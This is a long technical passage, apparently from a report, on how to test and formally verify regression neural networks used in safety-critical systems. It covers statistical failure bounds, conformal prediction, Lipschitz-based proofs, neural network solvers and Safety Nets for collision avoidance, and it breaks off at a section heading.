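For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore 50%. An observer with prior parameters a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 starts with a median time to first failure of 1,000,000 hours. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure raises this median to only 1,001,000 hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

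Zakrzewski's calculations give a similar result. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing, ruling out p > 0.001 with 95% probability takes 2,994 tests, one fewer than before. If the engineer is already certain that p is below 0.002 and considers all values up to that limit equally likely, the formula saves only about 50 tests.

A prior has a much larger effect if it includes the possibility that the network never fails. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that careful development is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular failure rate. Suppose an engineer gives a torque network a 50% chance of being perfect and, if it is imperfect, considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After only 18 passed tests, the probability of perfection is 95%. But imperfect networks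 that reach final testing are usually quite good. If they typically fail once in 10,000 cases, the same 18 tests leave the probability at about 50%. The result depends almost entirely on what the engineer assumes about imperfect networks.

Priors could come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight successful networks, the ninth would therefore have a 10% chance of missing its target. This assumes that the projects are comparable and that someone has established that the first eight met their targets.

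Engineers can also combine several systems so that a single failure does no harm. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote, each failing once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

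Experiments on conventional programs contradict the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

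The same can happen with two torque networks. Suppose cold starts at altitude make up 0.2% of use, and each network independently has a 50% chance of exceeding the tolerance in each such start but never exceeds it elsewhere. Each network then has an exceedance rate of 0.1%. Both fail together in 0.2% × 25% = 0.05% of cases, which is 500 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their exceedance rates. If they were trained on the same bench data, with the same gap at cold starts, the overlap would probably be even larger.

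Independence is still a common assumption. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. In their design, three units must agree, or the system falls back to a safe state. They calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, if the redundant channels are stochastically independent. Butler and Finelli object that testing this assumption directly takes as long as testing the whole system. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, testers would probably not see one in 100 years of running the system.

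Tests, a good development record and redundancy together support a stronger claim than any one of them alone. But Littlewood and Strigini found the gain modest, often several orders of magnitude short of what critical systems need. In 2011 they stood by this conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

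Despite this conclusion, testing may still be enough for a car's torque monitor. If the monitor matters only when another fault has already caused surplus torque, the safety analysis may need only modest reliability on those occasions. A claimed failure probability of one in a thousand per occasion is then useful, and a week of bench testing can support it.

### Correlated samples

The zero-failure bound requires independent tests, but neighbouring samples in a recording are nearly identical. A car that logs 100 samples per second collects 100,000 of them in less than 17 minutes, and these amount to far fewer than 100,000 independent tests.

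The cost is easy to calculate for the mean error. Suppose each error has variance σ², and the correlation between errors k samples apart is ρᵏ. The variance of the mean of n errors is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ] ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), with k = 1, …, n − 1.

For independent samples, it would be σ²/n. The correlated data are therefore worth

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent samples. For ρ = 0.99 and n = 100,000, this is 100,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 500. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 Nm, the uncertainty of the mean is 0.13 Nm instead of 0.009 Nm.

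Even this is optimistic for a real drive. The formula assumes that the correlation fades within seconds, but the engine, the fuel and the weather stay the same for the whole journey. Driving for longer in the same conditions doesn't average out their effect.

The number 500 also applies only to the mean error. For exceedances, the relevant quantity is how much one exceedance raises the probability of another, which testers can't estimate from a recording that contains none. It is safer to count whole journeys. If testers choose 3,000 journeys independently from the operational profile and none contains an exceedance, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one journey in a thousand does. This claim is much weaker than the per-sample bound that the raw sample count would seem to justify, but the data support it.

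Correlation also weakens the protection that filters provide. Zakrzewski considers an aircraft network that runs ten times per second, with a filter that suppresses isolated errors. A limit of one failure per billion hours allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per output. (The patent application gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If only three wrong outputs in a row cause harm and errors are independent, each output may be wrong with probability p = 3 × 10⁻⁵, since p³ is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

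However, Zakrzewski warns that once the input enters a region where the network fails, it will probably still be there at the next output. If a single error has probability p and each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 0.81p. The permitted p is then 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the filter provides almost no benefit.

### The reference value and the tested network

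Engineers can allow for errors in the reference value on the test bench by tightening the limit. If the torque sensor can be off by 1 Nm and the tolerance is 10 Nm, they count a test as passed only when the measured error is at most 9 Nm.

A simulation has no such simple limit on its error. If there is a 1% chance that the fuel-tank simulation contains a mistake that hides a dangerous error in the network, that chance is still 1% after the network passes 20 billion comparisons. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011, arguing that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the reference answers had become more important than the number of tests.

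Zakrzewski uses the simulation's inaccuracy to argue for random testing. Engineers already accept some statistical uncertainty about whether the simulation matches the aircraft, so he thinks an additional uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ should be acceptable. This is a reasonable defence against people who insist on deterministic tests. But the same inaccuracy makes 10⁻⁹ a poor description of the risk in flight, which may depend mostly on how well the simulation matches the aircraft.

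The tested network must also be the one that enters service. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the operational hardware. If engineers round the weights to save memory, for example, they create a new function, whose errors may differ from those of the tested network.

Retraining causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the network fails test 2,500 and the developer retrains it, the 2,499 earlier passes apply only to the old network, and the developer has to restart the count with fresh test points.

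### Modelling the operating domain to decide when to stop

The bound also requires testers to know the operational profile. Suppose the torque network passes 3,000 tests drawn from a profile with 0.2% cold starts at altitude, and the car is then sold in a region where they make up 4%. The test results are compatible with exceedances in half of these cold starts and nowhere else, an overall rate of 0.1%. In the new region, that rate would rise to 2%, 20 times the original limit.

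In his September 2026 report, Wiesbrock proposes writing the profile as an explicit model, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. Engineers first divide the domain into combinations of classes, such as "cold" and "high altitude", much as they do when counting cells for coverage. They then assign a probability to each combination.

Filling in thousands of probabilities by hand is impractical, so engineers specify only how often each class occurs overall and describe the main dependencies with simple functions, such as low temperatures becoming more likely with altitude. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic trains, with models of the weather, the track and the signals. His report concentrates on recognition systems, but the method needs only a pass or fail for each test, so it also works for a regression network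 if a tolerance defines which errors are acceptable.

The number of tests then follows from the required failure probability p₀. In one version, Wiesbrock assumes that the true failure probability p is about half of p₀ and calculates

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the risk of wrongly rejecting a network with the assumed p, β is the risk of wrongly accepting one at p₀, and z is the corresponding value of the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). For p₀ = 0.001, p = 0.0005 and risks of 5% each, testers need about 31,500 tests.

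This is more than ten times the 2,995 tests of the zero-failure bound, but the longer test is much less likely to reject a good network. A network with p = 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without an exceedance. In the longer test, it would produce about 16 exceedances and pass 95% of the time. For the torque estimator, the longer test would take about nine weeks on the bench.

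Wiesbrock's other formula, n ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ / d)² p̂, gives the number of tests needed to estimate the failure rate to within ±d, where p̂ is the observed rate. If the tests produce no failures, the formula is useless because p̂ = 0 gives n ≥ 0, and the zero-failure bound is the right one to use.

Wiesbrock also considers a system that must detect people on railway tracks and miss at most one in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. He therefore applies the requirement to each group separately.

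For the torque network, engineers could do the same with ten groups of operating conditions. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% in each group takes about 30,000 passed tests in total. Dividing the 5% risk among the ten claims, so that they all hold together with 95% confidence, raises the total to about 53,000.

The proposal's weak point is the source of its probabilities. Engineers can check common conditions against statistics, but they will often have to guess how often a rare combination occurs. If the assumed share of cold starts at altitude is 0.2% and the real share is 1%, their contribution to the exceedance rate is five times what the tests suggest. Writing down the assumed probabilities at least lets an assessor question them, which is difficult when they are implicit in whatever data the team happened to collect.

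### Bounds based on the training error

All these methods need separate test data. Learning theory offers *generalisation bounds*, which put an upper limit on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its true error. These bounds could be attractive when measurements are expensive, because the developer could use every measurement for training.

A simple version starts with one network that the developer fixed before seeing the data. By the general formula in Zakrzewski's comparison, the probability that m random points understate its exceedance rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). But training picks one network out of many, and it favours those that happen to look good on these points. To be safe, the bound must hold for all N networks that training could have produced. This multiplies the risk by N. Setting N e^(−2mε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with confidence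 1 − δ,

true exceedance rate ≤ training exceedance rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Take a small torque network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. It has 541 weights and constants. If the computer stores each as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2¹⁷³¹² different networks, so ln N is about 12,000. With 10,000 training points, no exceedances among them and 95% confidence, the bound is

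√(12,003 / 20,000) ≈ 0.77.

The developer can therefore claim only that the exceedance rate is below 77%. A separate test of 2,995 points with no exceedances would have lowered this bound to 0.1%. The developer would need about 6 billion training points to get the same bound from the formula. Storing each weight in 8 bits lowers the formula's bound from 77% to 39%, which is still useless for safety.

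The bound is so loose because it also covers networks that memorise all 10,000 points and fail everywhere else. Bounds that take into account which network training actually found can be much tighter. But all of these bounds need assumptions about how the data were collected. The bound above requires points drawn independently from the operational profile, whereas Latin hypercube sampling and active learning deliberately choose training points differently. For a network with four inputs, measuring a separate test set is much easier than trying to do without one.

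### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* attaches an interval to each output instead of bounding the exceedance rate for a fixed tolerance. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside n calibration points not used in training and calculates the network's absolute error at each one. For a target coverage c, the developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)c⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this error is q, the interval for a new output ŷ is ŷ ± q.

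The method works because a new error is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors, provided that all the points come from the same distribution and their order doesn't matter. The probability that the interval contains the true value is therefore at least c and, if no two errors are equal, at most c + 1/(n + 1). This holds however inaccurate the network is, but larger errors make the intervals wider.

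The documentation of MAPIE, a Python package for calculating such intervals, demonstrates this with a decision tree on artificial data. With six calibration points and a target of 80%, the position is ⌈5.6⌉ = 6, so q is the largest of the six errors. In theory, the intervals contain 6/7 of new values, or 85.7%. Over nearly 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data, the average coverage settled near this figure.

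But an engineer calibrates a network only once. With six calibration points, there is a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that the intervals contain less than 80% of new values. To get a guarantee for that one calibration, engineers can use the zero-failure bound. If they set q to the largest of 2,995 calibration errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that a new error has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding q. For the torque estimator, they would then check whether q is below 10 Nm.

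Conformal prediction also guarantees coverage only on average over the domain. In the invented comparison of two torque networks, network A was off by 40 Nm at the 0.2% of points that were cold starts at altitude and by 2 Nm elsewhere. With a target of 99% and plenty of calibration data, q is 2 Nm. The intervals then contain the true value in 99.8% of cases, which is above the target, but they miss it at every cold start at altitude, where they are as narrow as everywhere else despite the dangerous 40 Nm error.

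Engineers can calibrate each group of conditions separately, which would give cold starts an interval of ±40 Nm and reveal the problem. Each group then needs its own calibration points, at least 999 for a target of 99.9%, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. Engineers also have to know which groups matter, and they can't make the groups so small that each contains a single operating point.

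The number of passed tests is not enough to support a claim about every operating point. Littlewood and Strigini note that testers of conventional software cannot assume continuity, since a program may work at one input and fail at a nearby one. Most regression networks are continuous functions, so a proven limit on how steeply the error can change would extend each passed test to a small region around the tested point.

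## Proofs that hold between the test points

A *Lipschitz constant* K is an upper limit on how fast the error can change between operating points. For any two operating points x and z, the errors e satisfy

|e(x) − e(z)| ≤ K × (distance between x and z).

Suppose the car's torque estimator is off by 3 Nm at 2,100 revolutions per minute and by 5 Nm at 2,200, and the error changes by at most 0.05 Nm per revolution per minute. Going up from 2,100, the error can rise to at most 3 + 0.05t after t revolutions per minute. A similar limit applies going down from 2,200. The two limits cross at 2,170, where both allow 6.5 Nm. In general, the largest possible error between two tests at a distance d is

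(e₁ + e₂ + K d) / 2.

With a tolerance of 10 Nm, these two tests cover every speed between them, as long as the other inputs stay the same. If K were 0.2, the formula would give 14 Nm, and the engineer would have to place the tests closer together.

K is hard to find. The error is the difference between the network's output and the engine's, so its rate of change is at most the sum of theirs. Engineers can calculate the network's rate from its weights, but they need physical knowledge to bound the engine's, because measurements give only a lower limit. If the engine has a steep, unmeasured resonance, a proof that assumes 0.05 gives a false bound. The method therefore suits networks that replace a table or a simulation, because a program can calculate how fast those change.

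### Zakrzewski's method for fuel gauges

Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, used this idea for networks that replace large lookup tables. His patent on aircraft fuel gauging gives the full procedure:

1. The engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, which together define a rectangular domain. The software moves any input outside these limits to a nearby point inside.
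2. A program divides each input's range into equal steps and so cuts the domain into cells. The steps match those of the lookup table or subdivide them, which keeps the table's function smooth inside each cell.
3. At every corner of every cell, the program calculates the network's output, the table's output and the difference between them. It also calculates the gradients of both functions, meaning their slopes in each direction.
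4. It calculates how fast these gradients can change.
5. From these numbers it derives an upper and a lower limit on the error in each cell. The most extreme limits over all the cells hold for the whole domain.

For a network with one hidden layer, Zakrzewski gives several formulas for the Lipschitz constant. One of them is

K_f = g × Σ |vₖ| √(wₖ₁² + … + wₖₙ²).

Here wₖ₁ to wₖₙ are the weights from the n inputs to neuron k, vₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and g is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. For the small network f = 3 tanh(2x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), this gives 3√5 + √2, or about 8.1. The network's steepest actual slope is about 6.7. The formula overestimates it by adding the neurons' steepest slopes as if they all occurred at the same point and in the same direction.

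The upper limit on the error in a cell is

ē + G D + ½ (K′_f + K′_φ) D₂.

The average error at the corners is ē, and G is the steepest slope at which the error rises from any corner into the cell. D is the largest average distance between a point in the cell and its corners, and D₂ is the largest average squared distance. K′_f and K′_φ are upper bounds on how fast the gradients of the network and the table, respectively, can change.

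Using the gradients makes the bound much tighter. Suppose the torque network replaces a table, a cell is 100 revolutions per minute wide, and the error is 3 Nm at both ends. The network and the table can each change by up to 0.1 Nm per revolution per minute. A bound based only on these limits has to allow for the network rising at its steepest where the table falls at its steepest, which gives 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 13 Nm in the middle of the cell. But a well-trained network rises and falls with the table, so the error changes more slowly. If the error's slope at the ends is at most 0.01, and the two gradients together change by at most 0.0004 per revolution per minute, the bound is 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 Nm.

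If the result is still too high, the program uses smaller cells and repeats the calculation. Halving the cell width halves D and reduces D₂ to a quarter. The engineer can also calculate separate constants for each cell, because most neurons don't reach their steepest slope within a small range of inputs.

The sensor signals in a real fuel gauge depend on each other. When the fuel level rises, several pressure readings rise together, so the possible readings do not fill a rectangle. Zakrzewski therefore places the grid over state variables of the tank that can vary independently, such as two attitude angles, the fuel height, the temperature and the acceleration. A simulation converts each state into sensor readings, and the network converts the readings into a fuel mass. The Lipschitz constant of the combined function is at most the product of the constants of the simulation and the network.

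Sensor noise adds another term, K_f × ζ, where ζ is the length of the largest possible noise vector. Suppose nine pressure sensors can each be off by up to 0.1 kPa, and the network's output changes by at most 50 kg per kPa. Then ζ = √9 × 0.1 = 0.3 kPa, and the noise adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 kg to the bound, however fine the grid is.

All of this holds only if the table or simulation is right. Zakrzewski suggests widening the noise limits to cover differences between the simulated and real sensor signals, and says the authority may have to certify the simulation and the sensors too. Wider limits cover only errors in the simulated readings. If the simulation assigns the wrong fuel mass to a state, the network can be wrong by the same amount and still match the simulation perfectly.

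### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

To see how many tests a grid needs, suppose all inputs run from 0 to 1, the error has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and the tolerance leaves 0.05 for growth between the tests. Each test sits in the middle of a cell with side length s. With n inputs, the farthest points are the corners of the cell, at a distance of s√n/2. The side length therefore has to satisfy

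10 × s√n/2 ≤ 0.05, or s ≤ 0.01/√n.

This takes about 100√n steps per input and (100√n)ⁿ tests in total. The times below assume 20 million evaluations per second.

| Inputs | Steps per input | Tests | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Under a millisecond |
| 2 | 141 | 20,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 80 seconds |
| 6 | 245 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 months |

A network with four inputs is easy to test if a computer supplies the reference values. On a test bench, at three minutes per point, the same 1.6 billion tests would take about 9,000 years.

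With six inputs, tightening the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 5 cuts the number of tests by a factor of 64 and reduces the computing time to about two days. A tight constant is difficult to find for networks with several hidden layers, because a simple bound multiplies the layers' growth rates. If it overestimates the rate of each of three layers by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high. Zakrzewski later proposed random tests for networks with many inputs, but these give only a statistical bound.

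### Bounding a whole region at once

Later methods calculate limits on the network's output over a whole region instead of starting from individual points. The simplest is *interval arithmetic*, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron through the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x + 1), output = b − a.

Neuron a lies between 0 and 1, and b lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an output between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, although they depend on the same input and can't reach opposite extremes at the same time.

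*Linear bounds* keep this information by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. Here, a is at least 0 and at most (x + 1)/2, while b equals x + 1 over the whole range. The output is therefore at least (x + 1)/2 and at most x + 1, so it lies between 0 and 2. In larger networks, the program substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs, as *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes. Both techniques are forms of *abstract interpretation*, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it.

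If the bound is too loose, the program can split the region. For negative x, neuron a is always 0 and the output is x + 1. For positive x, a equals x and the output is 1. Together the two halves give the exact output range, 0 to 1. Repeated splitting is called *branch and bound*.

Exact solvers treat every such neuron as a choice between off and on. *Reluplex*, published in 2017, was the first solver of its kind designed specifically for deep neural networks, according to Christensen and colleagues. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. These collision avoidance networks have five inputs and choose among five pieces of advice, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls them the oldest benchmark in the field. Computing time can grow exponentially with network size, because 100 neurons allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of off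 and on.

For regression, the engineer also has to express the tolerance as limits on the output. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a talk about networks that replace simulations, presents a property that requires the output to stay between a lower and an upper limit throughout a region around a known point. If the engineer knows the true torque in a cell lies between 140 and 146 Nm, and the tolerance is 10 Nm, the network's output has to stay between 136 and 150 Nm. The proof then holds for every combination of true and estimated torque in the cell. But if the true torque varies by more than 20 Nm within the cell, no output can satisfy the limits, and the engineer needs smaller cells.

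### A verified bound for a fuel gauge

Sidrane and colleagues applied an exact solver to the fuel gauge network whose worst errors random sampling had missed. The network is an *inverse model*. Physics determines the sensor readings that a given fuel mass produces, and the network works backwards from the readings to the mass.

They turned the question into an optimisation problem and let a commercial solver search for the largest difference between the true and the estimated mass. For each neuron with input x and output t = max(0, x), they used four inequalities:

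t ≥ 0, t ≥ x, t ≤ u z, t ≤ x − l(1 − z).

Here l and u are known limits on x, and z is either 0 or 1. The inequalities force t to equal x when z = 1 and to equal 0 when z = 0. The solver can therefore treat the network as a set of linear rules plus one yes-or-no decision per neuron.

The physical model contains sines, products and other curved functions, which don't fit this format. Sidrane and colleagues bounded each one above and below with chains of straight segments. The true function always lies between these bounds, so the solver may overestimate the error but never underestimate it.

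The network had three hidden layers with 64, 32 and 12 neurons. The domain consisted of 7,488 cells, because the height of the fuel came from a lookup table. The calculation took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores. Preparing each cell separately would have taken days, so the team prepared the model and the network once for all the cells and then narrowed the limits for each one. They also sampled random points in each cell first and then had the solver search only for larger errors, which saved up to 16% of the time.

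The bound leaves out the rarest noise. The model has 12 noise variables with normal distributions, which are unbounded, so Sidrane and colleagues restricted each to three standard deviations. This covers 0.9973¹², or about 96.8%, of the possible noise. The other 3.2% can produce errors above the bound. If the gauge takes one reading per second and the noise is independent each time, about two readings per minute fall outside the proof. Allowing six standard deviations would leave out about two or three readings in 100 million, but it could raise the proven error, which is already about 15% at worst.

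Sidrane and colleagues criticise Zakrzewski's method because it handles only one hidden layer, compares the network with a table instead of the true model, and needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their method removes the first two limits and, in principle, the need for a grid, although the fuel gauge still required one because of the height table. They expect their method to fail for networks with more than a million weights and to slow down if the physical model contains more nested products.

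### Splitting only where the proof fails

A uniform grid divides easy regions as finely as difficult ones. Collins Aerospace refines only the difficult regions, as Clavière (2025) describes in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. Engineers split the input space into regions and use abstract interpretation to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and split the region further. Clavière reports that this worked for a network that performs an avionics function.

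Splitting only the regions where the proof fails can greatly reduce the number of proofs needed. Suppose a domain with four inputs starts with 256 regions, and a tenth of the proofs fail at every stage. The engineer halves each failed region along every input, which produces 16 smaller ones. After three rounds of splitting, the program has attempted about 2,400 proofs. Splitting every region in each round would have produced more than a million regions.

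Clavière calls the result a formal guarantee of generalisation. Unlike the statistical bounds, which hold only with a certain confidence, it carries no risk that an unrepresentative sample makes it wrong. He limits the method to networks that approximate functions with few inputs and well-defined ranges. Adding data helps the proof only if the engineer knows how the correct function behaves between the data points, either from a formula or from a limit on how fast it can grow.

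Correlated inputs can also cause difficulty. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, another talk from Collins Aerospace, Liu explains that engineers usually define the domain as a box built from the range of each input in the training data. When sensors are correlated, most of this box may consist of combinations of readings that no aircraft will produce. A solver can then report a large error for one of these combinations, but such a counterexample is irrelevant to certification.

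Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which current solvers can handle directly. This removes many impossible combinations, but some can remain. If two sensor readings always lie on a curve, for example, the hull includes the whole area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. The hull can also leave out real conditions beyond the recorded data. For a fuel gauge, Zakrzewski's approach of describing the state of the tank seems better if the simulation is good.

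### What solvers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these solvers compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines. In the tiny network above, replacing the lower line a ≥ 0 with a ≥ x gives the exact range of 0 to 1 without splitting.

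The benchmarks include the small ACAS Xu networks as well as image networks such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. A typical task for an image network is to check whether it still recognises one image if each pixel changes slightly, which covers a tiny region of the set of all images. Success on such a task doesn't show that a solver can verify a regression network of that size over its whole domain.

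The time allowed also matters. A benchmark may take at most six hours, for example 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. If an engineer divides the torque estimator's domain into 10,000 cells and each proof takes a second, the whole domain takes less than three hours. At 3.6 minutes per cell, it would take 25 days. For a network with four inputs and a few hundred neurons, full verification is realistic if the engineer has a reliable reference function. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of tools for collision avoidance, which found that none was both complete (able to settle every question) and able to handle large problems.

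The competition also introduced a more expressive format for the properties to be proved. According to Ladner and colleagues, the old format could not describe properties that involve several networks or the same network more than once. Engineers need the second kind of property to state that an output must never fall when a certain input rises, since this compares one network's outputs for two different inputs. Ducoffe lists such a requirement for networks that replace simulations.

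Comparing two networks is useful when engineers round the weights to save memory on the operational hardware. If a solver proves that the rounded network's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.5 Nm, and an earlier proof limits the original's error to 9 Nm, then the rounded network's error is at most 9.5 Nm, and engineers don't have to repeat the earlier proof.

Small differences in arithmetic remain a problem because many solvers treat values as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The competition used to accept counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the inputs of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its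 points, but the result does not count against a tool that reports a proof. Such a difference is negligible for a torque estimate but can matter for collision avoidance, where two manoeuvres may have almost equal scores.

Solvers can also contain programming errors. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. At least one of the 2026 tools, ACT, compares its calculated bounds with sample runs of the network to detect such errors. An engineer can run the same check on any solver. A single output outside a "proven" range shows that something is wrong.

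### Safety Nets

With a *Safety Net*, developers check the network at every point of a known table and store the correct answer in a smaller table wherever the network is wrong. During operation, the system first looks for the current input in the smaller table. If the input isn't there, the system uses the network's answer, which the developers have already checked at that point.

In their August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the two simplified collision avoidance systems. The final networks output the recommended manoeuvre directly instead of the scores. They were right at more than 97% of the grid points on average:

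| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Computing an answer took less than 60 microseconds on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one answer per second. The corrections for VerticalCAS are so large because each stored point takes up about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 bytes per point would be enough, reducing the total to about 20 MiB (one MiB is about 1.05 million bytes).

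Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based version of ACAS X needs. This comparison favours the Safety Nets, because HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are much simpler than the real system. HorizontalCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte for the correct manoeuvre at each grid point would need about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets. The networks may become worthwhile at full scale, where the study estimates up to 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, but nobody has yet shown how many corrections would then be necessary.

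The same idea would work for a regression network if developers stored a correction for each grid point where the error exceeds a tolerance. They would need a trusted reference value for every grid point, so a Safety Net is suitable for replacing a table but not for estimating the torque of an engine measured at only a few thousand points.

Because the guarantee applies only at the grid points, the system rounds the aircraft's position, speed and direction to the nearest one. The network therefore never receives an untested input, but its answer is correct for a slightly different encounter. HorizontalCAS uses 41 bearings from −180° to 180°, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced. Rounding can then shift the bearing by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 50,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of almost 4,000 feet.

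Christensen and colleagues note that the original table-based systems interpolate scores between grid points, so their advice can differ from a Safety Net's. Suppose a left turn scores 10 at one grid point and 4 at the next, while a right turn scores 8 and 9. For an aircraft 40% of the way from the first point to the second, interpolation gives 7.6 for left and 8.4 for right, so the table-based system recommends a right turn. A Safety Net rounds to the first point and recommends a left turn.

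Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study of ACAS Xu, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, that gave a stronger guarantee. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, with the table's grid values as their boundaries. For each box, solvers checked whether the network could give advice inconsistent with the table anywhere inside. A fast program based on linear bounds ran first, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, checked the boxes it could not settle. If a box failed or remained unsettled, the Safety Net stored the table's entries for it. The proof therefore covers continuous inputs, and the system doesn't need to round them.

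But the box-by-box proof covered a much smaller part of the problem, because it fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters with zero seconds left until the closest approach. The 2026 study covers all the times in the two simplified tables, but only at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous inputs for future work. Until then, a developer who uses their Safety Nets needs separate evidence that the advice for the nearest grid point is also safe for the aircraft's actual position.

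## Learned dynamic models: why passing tests says less

Testers can check a static network one operating point at a time, but the output of a learned dynamic model also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a torque model for the car includes the delay of its turbocharger. At 2,500 revolutions per minute with the pedal fully down, the engine might deliver 120 Nm just after the driver presses the pedal and 200 Nm two seconds later. A passed test at this speed and pedal position covers only one of these histories.

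### Three ways to give a network a memory

The simplest way is to feed an ordinary network with past values:

ŷ(t) = f(u(t−1), …, u(t−m), y(t−1), …, y(t−m)).

Here u is the input, y the output and m the number of past values.

A *recurrent network* instead keeps an internal state h, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In the minimal gated unit, which De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks*, analyse, the update is

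h(t+1) = (1 − g) h(t) + g h̃(t).

The candidate h̃ is a new value computed from the input and the old state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces. Training determines what the numbers in h represent, and they usually don't correspond to anything an engineer could measure.

In a *learned state equation*, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), the engineer chooses the number of state variables and sometimes their physical meaning, such as position and velocity. Part of f can come from physics, and a network learns the rest.

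Engineers can test a model in two ways. In *one-step prediction*, the model starts each step from measured past values. In *free-run simulation*, it receives measurements only at the start and then continues from its own predictions. Schoukens and Ljung recommend prediction models for control, where new measurements keep arriving, and simulation models for studying new situations. A model that replaces the car's torque sensor has to run freely, because there is no longer a sensor to supply past outputs.

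### A billion cells, most of them unreachable

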